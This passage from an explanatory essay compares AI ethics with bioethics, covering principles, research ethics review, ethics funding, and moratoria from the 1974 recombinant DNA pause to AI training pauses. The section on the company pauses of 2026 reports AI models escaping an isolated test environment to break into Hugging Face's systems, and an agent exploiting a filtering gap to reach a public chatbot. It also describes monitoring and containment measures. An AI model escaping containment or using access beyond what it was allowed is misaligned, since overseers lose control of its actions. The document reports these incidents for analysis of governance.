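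The council's approach also favoured ageing as a topic. *Beyond Therapy* organised its chapters around human desires instead of particular technologies, so it could discuss the wish for an ageless body before anyone had found a treatment. The council's chairman had been writing about that wish for years. Cryonics might have fitted into the same chapter, but it adds little to the question of whether a very long life is good. Most of the questions specific to cryonics are practical, such as who controls the body, what happens if the company fails and what a hospital should allow at the bedside. Someone could have written rules for all of these without knowing whether revival will ever work.

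## Principles and ethics review: what AI ethics borrowed

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies began publishing ethical principles for artificial intelligence, many of them taken from medical ethics. Conferences and universities also began to review AI research, partly on the model of the boards that approve experiments on people. Bioethicists had developed the medical principles and the review boards for existing patients and research subjects, not for technologies like cloning or life extension.

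### Four principles and a fifth

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a report for a European initiative, proposed five principles for a "Good AI Society". *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six prominent documents, including the Montreal Declaration and a report by a House of Lords committee, which together contained 47 principles. It sorted these under the four principles of bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability. A system is explicable if people can find out how it works and who is responsible for it. Floridi and Cowls argued that without explicability, nobody can tell whether a system is doing good, decide sensibly whether to rely on it, or know whom to blame.

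All 47 principles fitted the scheme, but it is hard to think of one that would not, because almost anything good that a system does counts as beneficence and almost anything bad breaks the rule of non-maleficence. Some of the words had also changed meaning. In medicine, respect for autonomy mainly means that a patient may accept or refuse treatment, but in the AI documents it mostly concerned how many decisions people should hand over to machines and whether they could take them back, as a pilot can by switching off the autopilot.

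Explicability also requires explanations that medicine often does without. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients slept and woke up. Tests can similarly show that an AI system is usually accurate, but someone refused a loan by the system may need to know why in order to appeal. The case for explicability is therefore strongest where AI systems make decisions that the people affected can challenge.

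Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) conducted a broader survey. They found 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016, and counted the principles in each. They worked at a health ethics laboratory in Zurich, and Vayena had also contributed to the 2018 report.

| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Share | One of the four medical principles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | No |
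| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Yes |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Yes |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | No |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | No |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Yes |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Yes |

No principle appeared in every document, and two of the four medical principles appeared in fewer than half. Autonomy, which had changed medicine most, came last of these seven. The difference from Floridi and Cowls's result may be partly due to who wrote the documents. Floridi and Cowls had chosen statements by bodies with many kinds of members, whereas private companies produced 19 of the documents in the wider count, more than any other group.

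Documents that used the same word also recommended different measures. To make systems more transparent, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. This was a large disagreement, because an audit lets an outsider find things the company would rather hide.

### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles had worked in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacked. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders, and the people a system judges, such as defendants in court, may not be its customers. Medicine's long history as a profession has also produced detailed accounts of what a good doctor does,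 while the codes of the main computing associations are short and abstract by comparison.

The third thing was a set of tested methods for putting principles into practice. Clinicians rarely argue from the four principles directly, because hospital policies, ethics committees and past cases have turned them into more specific guidance. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, while most programmers don't need a licence.

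Mittelstadt therefore thought that agreement on principles hid deeper disagreements. Suppose two lenders both promise fairness. One approves the same share of applicants from two ethnic groups, and the other applies the same credit standard to everyone. If the groups differ in wealth, these policies will usually give different results, and the lenders' shared commitment to fairness doesn't determine which is right. He also cited a 2018 study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on other codes found that they reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

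The history of medicine supports part of this argument. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to a profession with a common aim and very old duties, but neither stopped them. After the scandal, Congress made federal research money depend on ethical review. This suggests that legal accountability matters more than a shared aim or a long history, and a legislature can create it much faster.

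An AI company is also more like a drug company than a doctor. Both kinds of company answer to shareholders and never meet most of the people who use their products. Governments make drug companies test each drug and get permission to sell it, rather than relying on the companies' professional culture. Mittelstadt considered this comparison and replied that medical companies are strictly regulated. That is true, but it means a government could fill much of the gap by regulating AI companies, without first turning programmers into something like doctors.

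### What Véliz and others replied

Véliz read the same history more hopefully in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, also published in 2019. She pointed out that medical ethics was once undeveloped too. Until the 1970s doctors had little more than "do no harm" to guide them. It gave them as little help as the motto "Don't be evil" gave engineers at Google, since almost nobody thinks of themselves as evil. Scandals and new machines then forced medicine to improve its ethics, and she thought the same could happen to technology companies.

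Véliz recommended independent codes of ethics, ethics committees and respect for autonomy. The American Medical Association's 1847 code said a patient's obedience should be "prompt and implicit", but its modern code says patients may refuse any treatment. She thought technology companies were still at the earlier stage, because they changed their terms of service without notice and designed products to hold people's attention against their wishes. She wanted every technology company to have an ethics committee with job security for its members and the power to block grossly unethical projects.

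Hospital ethics committees get some of their standing from outside the hospital, including from courts, as in the Quinlan case, while a company's committee has only the standing the company gives it. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside AI ethics board about a week after forming it. Véliz, who knew of the Google case, agreed with Mittelstadt that computing should become a licensed profession. She was more confident than he was that a code of ethics could influence people before the law backed it.

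Principles might influence behavior by changing what professionals regard as normal. A doctor who believes that patients should decide for themselves will explain an operation properly, while one who doesn't may just collect a signature. If AI developers came to believe in fairness in the same way, they might also follow later laws more willingly. This is plausible, but the 2018 study gives little reason to expect it to happen just because an association publishes a code.

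Other critics think AI ethics borrowed from the wrong part of medicine. In *We Have Met AI, and It Is Not Us*, Wolpe notes that bioethics mostly deals with episodes in people's lives, such as an operation, and that cloning and genetic engineering have touched very few people. He considers AI different in kind. In *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, Nyrup (2021) proposed that AI ethics learn from public health ethics, where officials make decisions for whole populations and need fair procedures for settling disagreements. That seems a better model for a system that affects millions of people who disagree about it.

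Another question is which profession's ethics should apply to AI. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) argues that researchers studying AI's values have paid little attention to the ethics of particular occupations, such as translation and medicine. A chatbot that gives medical advice does part of a doctor's job, so one could hold it to a doctor's rules on confidentiality even though its developers are not doctors. Adopting such rules would give AI companies some of the tested norms that Mittelstadt found missing, at least for jobs that already have them.

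### From guidelines to European law

The medical principles reached European law indirectly. In 2019 a European Commission expert group that included Floridi proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It left out beneficence. The group turned these principles into seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on international principles notes that the EU's AI Act refers to the group's guidelines.

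The guidelines remain voluntary, but the Act, which came into force in 2024, gives some of the same ideas legal force. For example, companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the Act works through data rather than outcomes. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but a company that builds one, such as a system for choosing whom to hire, will have to check that its training data are suitable and representative. The Act does not specify how equal the results for different groups must be, so part of the argument about fairness remains unsettled.

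For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. This provides some of the accountability that Mittelstadt wanted. But European lawmakers have treated AI more like a medical device than like medical practice. The Act regulates products and the companies that make or use them, and does not license developers or give them a general duty of loyalty to users.

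### Harm to people outside the study

American universities check research on people through institutional review boards, which apply rules that grew out of the Belmont Report. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains why these boards miss most AI research. The boards protect human subjects, and a team that develops an algorithm may not have any. Under federal rules, a board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This rule stops a board from blocking a study because it dislikes what others might do with the results. But it also lets a board approve a face recognition project without asking whether a government might use it to track dissidents.

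Xenotransplantation raised the same problem, because a virus could spread from the patient to strangers. Regulators responded with rules for that technology alone. AI researchers had no similar rules, so their conferences tried to provide a substitute.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The next year it introduced ethics guidelines, accepted several papers on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. At ICLR, another large conference, reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. They flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a lot over that period.

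Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied whether these flags change research. They used ICLR because it publishes rejected papers with their reviews. Of 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers found later public versions of 446 of these. Of the 446, 217 showed no visible change related to the concern, and 153 showed mainly changes in wording, such as an added paragraph about possible harms. Only 76, or 17%, showed changes to methods or procedures, such as the removal of details that identified people.

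Authors often promised more while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the promises after a rejection. The next conference usually had new reviewers who didn't know about the earlier flag. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review some projects before researchers collect their data.

The 17% could understate the flags' influence. It leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted. The figure could also overstate the flags' influence, because some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. Only three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview agreed, and one of them compared peer review to a coin flip.

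### Stanford's review before funding

Researchers are easier to influence before they receive funding. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), public funders had made little use of this because their application forms mostly asked about benefits to society and gave researchers little reason to mention harms. In 2020, a group at Stanford University that included the bioethicist David Magnus started the Ethics and Society Review, which covers applicants for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI.

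Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say how they will address them. The institute first chooses which projects it wants to fund, based on scientific merit. At least two members of a panel then read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. They can ask the researchers to respond or change their plans. The institute makes the final decision, but it releases the money only when the process is complete.

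In the first year the panel reviewed six large projects and 35 small ones. It asked for further discussion of all the large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team was developing AI tutors. The panel worried that schools might use them to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, and to work with experts on educational equality.

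Another team was working on noninvasive ways to detect stress at work. Employers could misuse this technology, and the team's main response was to promise to explain its privacy protections in every paper. The panel accepted the promise, though Nishi and colleagues would probably have counted it as a change of wording.

In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects replied. If the review made no difference to the other 12, the share falls to about 37%. Bernstein and colleagues also did not measure what researchers would have done without the review, and some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of being reviewed. The result is encouraging, but it is based on what researchers said about their plans, and nobody has yet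 shown that the review prevented a harm.

The review has continued, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter to the National Science Foundation. The panel's most common concerns were bias, raised in 80% of projects, and deliberate misuse, raised in 61%. Stanford University (2023) described the review as a model for several major technology companies. A company that copies it will lack one of its useful features, a panel whose members do not depend on the project's success.

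### "Ethification"

Some scholars call it "ethification" when institutions respond to disputes about technology by setting up ethics bodies and procedures. They see AI ethics as the latest such response. American bioethics gained its official role after research scandals. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment because members wanted technical advice to match the president's. The office began by warning about the side effects of new technologies, but it found these hard to foresee and moved towards setting out policy options. A Republican Congress closed it in 1995.

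The European Commission appointed ethics advisers on biotechnology in 1991, when it wanted growth in an industry that many citizens distrusted. It later funded research on ethical, legal and social aspects, its version of the genome project's programme. From about 2012 it promoted "responsible research and innovation", which aimed to involve companies and the public from the start.

Each approach answered complaints about earlier ones, for instance that experts had too much control or that ethicists arrived too late. Each also helped make a research programme acceptable to the public. The 2019 European guidelines on AI had the same two purposes. They asked developers to respect people's rights, and they warned that without trust people might not adopt AI and society would lose the economic benefits of AI. After publishing the guidelines, the Commission invited organisations to test and comment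 on the checklist at the end, but not on the principles.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, complained that the final text no longer contained "red lines" (uses of AI that Europe should never allow). Critics compare this with what Evans found in bioethics, because in both cases the discussion moved from whether to build something to how to build it well.

An ethics process can be worthwhile even if it aims to make people accept a technology. Drug regulators also make people more willing to take drugs, partly by refusing to approve some of them. A good test of an ethics process is therefore whether it can end in a refusal. The 2019 guidelines did badly on this test, but the AI Act later banned several uses, including some forms of social scoring, one of Metzinger's examples. The voluntary guidelines did not prevent a stricter law, although they may have delayed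 it.

### Who pays for AI ethics

AI companies pay for a good deal of AI ethics, just as the genome project paid for research on its own ethics. When Floridi and Cowls (2021) republished their article on the five principles, the funding note listed Facebook and Google alongside a British research council. Mittelstadt disclosed that money from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had once paid for his conference travel. His article is very critical of companies, so the money did not buy his agreement. As with drug companies and bioethics, it is harder to know whether funding affects which questions researchers choose.

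The two arrangements differ in how easily the funder can withdraw support. The law required the genome institute to keep funding ethics research, whatever its director thought of the results. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control very advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power.

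Company researchers also have less protection. Lori Andrews resigned from the genome project's working group after a quarrel, but she kept her job as a law professor. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in 2020 after a dispute with her managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. But people inside a company can examine a system before its release and sometimes change it. The genome project's ethicists could publish freely but could not change the sequencing.

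Véliz had warned that companies could rewrite their principles whenever they liked. Google did so in February 2025, when it openly removed its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help protect national security.

Some AI companies have tried to give power to people with less to gain from sales. In 2023 Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could not easily survive without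 its staff and Microsoft.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A non-profit foundation still appoints the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. This is far more power than the genome project's ethics group had. But at the time of the change nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's oversight was largely not independent of the company's leadership.

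## Moratoria: from recombinant DNA to pauses in AI training

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Biologists called the best-known one in 1974, over experiments that combined DNA from different species. People worried about AI have copied it several times, once at Asilomar, the conference centre where the biologists met in 1975.

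### What a moratorium needs

Someone with enough authority has to call a moratorium. When President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, he could only ask private clinics to observe the moratorium. A moratorium also has to name a specific act, and Congress never banned cloning because its members could not agree on which act to forbid. Finally, outsiders need a way to detect breaches, which they lacked when He Jiankui edited embryos.

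A halt can end on a set date or when a condition is met. A date is easy to check, but it may arrive before anyone has learned anything new. A condition ties the halt to its purpose, but someone has to decide whether it has been met. The 2015 gene-editing summit, for example, required "broad societal consensus" but gave nobody the job of declaring it.

Finally, a moratorium leaves someone worse off. Opponents of the proposed halt to xenotransplantation said it would harm patients waiting for organs. A company that halts its work alone risks losing its lead to rivals that continue.

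### The 1974 pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed a simple way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, which soon allowed many more laboratories to do such work.

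In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with ordinary animal DNA. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly how long the pause would last. Several of the signatories wanted to do the postponed experiments themselves, so the pause would hold back their own work too. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

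About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 1975. They replaced the halt with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. The biological precautions relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, had pressed his colleagues to use. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. Some participants resisted any rules until lawyers explained one evening that an infected technician could sue them. Nearly everyone voted for the final statement.

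The NIH turned the scale into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. This gave the rules some force in universities, but compliance was voluntary for companies. Detecting breaches was harder. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved ring. The public learned of the breach months later from a reporter at *Science*.

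### How the rules were relaxed

At Asilomar nobody had good data on the risk, so the containment levels were educated guesses. Over the next few years, microbiologists found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. Other researchers found that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, which made it unlikely that a bacterium would make a working animal protein by accident.

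Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The guidelines required a maximum-containment laboratory for this work, which delayed it. The bacteria infected the mice rarely or not at all, and were far less infectious than the virus itself. These results helped to justify relaxing the guidelines, which the NIH did in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

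Most of these experiments, therefore, would probably never have caused the harm that Berg and his colleagues feared, and the pause deserves little credit for preventing it. Watson came to regret signing the letter. But nobody had this evidence in 1974, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for time to look for it. The pause did more good by giving people a chance to set up rules that could change with the evidence than by preventing an epidemic.

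### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg later said that they had little time and doubted that participants could agree on such subjects. He was probably right about the agreement, but the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons. A conference in California could hardly have stopped that programme, but because participants discussed only accidents in well-run laboratories, they did not consider that one might exist.

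Critics also objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in 1976 that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Here the scientists themselves narrowed the debate, much as the commissions that Evans studied did.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the public could have weighed the risks of recombinant DNA research. When Harvard planned a laboratory for this research in 1976, the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the panel unanimously recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards, and the city agreed in early 1977. The residents took longer than the scientists had at Asilomar but reached much the same conclusion about safety.

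In February 2025, about 300 people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They included social scientists, security experts and others whom the original organisers had mostly left out, and they discussed biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms and the use of AI in biology. They produced a collection of appeals rather than a single agreed set of rules. The Arizona State scholar Ben Hurlbut had argued for years that Asilomar wrongly encouraged scientists to think they should decide which worries the public ought to have. The wider agenda in 2025 partly addressed his criticism, but the large and varied group had much more difficulty agreeing on what anyone should do, which showed why Berg had wanted a narrow agenda.

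One subject discussed at the anniversary, "mirror" bacteria, was closer to the 1974 letter. In December 2024, 38 scientists had warned in *Science* against making these bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life and which might escape our immune defences. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. Nobody was close to making such a bacterium, so researchers lost little by stopping.

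### Three AI appeals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, held an AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017, deliberately following the biologists' example. It published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all endorsed them. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should put strict controls on systems that could improve themselves. The principles did not require anyone to stop any work, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The signatories' companies continued to compete, and the California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

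In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter said that society had "hit pause" on dangerous technologies before, citing human cloning and changes to the human germline among its examples. These precedents are awkward because hardly anyone could clone a person or produce a gene-edited baby when the rules against doing so appeared, whereas several companies could already train the systems covered by the proposed pause.

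More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major laboratory agreed to stop. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk signed the letter after registering a new AI company, which he launched in July. The letter did bring the subject to politicians' attention, though GPT-4 itself had probably done as much to alarm them. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November.

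In October 2025 the institute went further, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed the statement. Like the summit on gene editing ten years earlier, it made consensus a condition for going ahead but did not specify who would measure it. Companies continued their work, and no major government adopted the ban.

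### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to halt some of their own work. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

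OpenAI also began monitoring more of its training, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said it did not need to slow down.

The next halt followed an incident on September 20. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for more gaps. In its safety case, the written argument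 that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

OpenAI began the wider pause within hours of disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On October 23, the company said it had resumed training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Between those dates, outsiders had only the company's statements as evidence that training had stopped.

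OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out specific safeguards for each stage from research to release. Training now runs offline, and staff can cut off the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might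 then build it first, and argued for slowing down instead.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | Eleven scientists | The company | The company |
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Pretraining of one model |
| What ended it | A conference and containment rules | The company's own tests | The company's own standard |
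| How long it lasted | About seven months | About four weeks between the announcements of the halt and the restart | At least six weeks |

### How much six weeks matters

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed about the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In the group's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

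The figure of two to three days is low because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can train the postponed model with better methods when they start. In 1974 scientists stopped the dangerous experiments, while Anthropic postponed one step and continued most of the work leading up to it. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since a company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that does little to slow the technology. The figure is also a poor measure of the improvements in security and alignment that Anthropic said it wanted from the delay.

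Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept to it through the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters think would add about two months. They consider even that too short and would prefer a real pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

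A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell a real delay from a convenient one, since Anthropic might have finished training one generation of models and moved its computers to later stages of the work. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could answer the question much better than a whistleblower if they were free to publish what they saw.

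### Where the comparison with biology fails

A pause in AI training would require persuading fewer people than the recombinant DNA moratorium did, so the number of actors does not weaken the comparison. By 1974 dozens of laboratories could have done the experiments it covered, and the method was spreading quickly, while only a handful of companies can train the most advanced AI models.

Violations of a pause on AI training would be easier to detect than violations of the recombinant DNA pause in some ways and harder in others. A data centre is harder to hide than a flask of bacteria, but outsiders who can see the building and the electricity it uses still can't see what its computers are doing. Biologists also wanted to publish, and a scientist who broke the pause could hardly have announced the result, whereas an AI company can make money from a model without saying how or when it trained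 it.

Commercial pressure is a much larger difference. No company was selling products made with recombinant DNA in 1974, although Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should deal with worries about a new technology early, because once corporations dominated the research it would be too late. Corporations already dominate AI research, and governments add further pressure. In September 2026 Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

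One can work out why a company that takes the danger seriously might still refuse to stop alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the same post, imagined a company that puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% if it builds advanced AI quickly, and at 60% if a less careful rival does. Suppose that pausing would raise the company's own figure to 85%, and let *q* be the chance that the pause hands the lead to the rival. Pausing is better if

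0.85(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q* > 0.80,

which means that *q* must be below 20%. If the rival stops too, *q* is close to zero and the pause is clearly worthwhile. The scientists of 1974 were nearly in that position, since everyone stopped together and the worst that most of them risked was a late publication. But the argument depends on the company's opinion of its rival. If it thought the rival would also manage 80%, it should pause unless it was certain to lose the lead. Every company has an incentive to think itself the careful one, and they cannot all be right.

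At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. No such pause has followed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours collective action backed by governments. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, which would put outside authority behind a halt, as the NIH did through its grants.

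AI companies also find it harder to agree on when to restart. Rowe and Martin could test a feared harm in mice, and their result was useful to every laboratory that used the same bacteria. When OpenAI closes a gap in its filtering, it learns that one containment system is stronger, but a more capable model may escape another way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured evidence of safety before any such training run continues, but acknowledges that each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A company may therefore have to redo much of its safety case for each model while its competitors are a few months behind.

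## Future and present harms in AI ethics

Most of the harms AI companies hoped to prevent by pausing have not happened. Some critics think these are the wrong harms to worry about while existing systems discriminate against job applicants, help governments watch their citizens and leave workers worse off. Others answer that if people wait until an advanced system has done serious damage, it will be too late to act. Nordmann and Roache had much the same argument about nanotechnology, but nobody had built the machines they were arguing about.

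### "Tomorrow's AI doomsday"

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next month *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of doomsday encouraged countries to race one another and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this kind of criticism, appealed to the basic rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

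The rule is sound, but it does not address the complaint about who benefits from warnings of future harms. Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google, called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Yet Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted people to concentrate on current problems, so companies can benefit from a focus on either present or future harms.

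Some critics now object to more than the order of priorities. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) consider even "responsible" use an untenable middle ground, because they blame the systems and the companies behind them, not the individual user. Kagan-Kans (2026) criticizes this attitude in *The left is missing out on AI*, arguing that the left convinced itself that AI was something to mock and ignore, and so ceded the discussion of its long-term effects to the right. *Why They Disagree* (2025), in its survey of opinions about AI risk, records a further argument from people who fear catastrophe, that humanity tends to respond only to immediate crises.

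### Does the future distract people from the present?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' case as a formal argument and tests its premises. The argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is causing now, because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist.

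They found little evidence for any of these effects. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings about the technology do. Industries that sell dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, which suggests that warnings about future harms had not distracted him from present ones.

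One of these researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The researchers rely partly on signs that public interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew. Interest and funding might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, but no one can observe whether they would have.

Researchers can make that comparison by experiment, at least for public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms or about its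 benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every topic.

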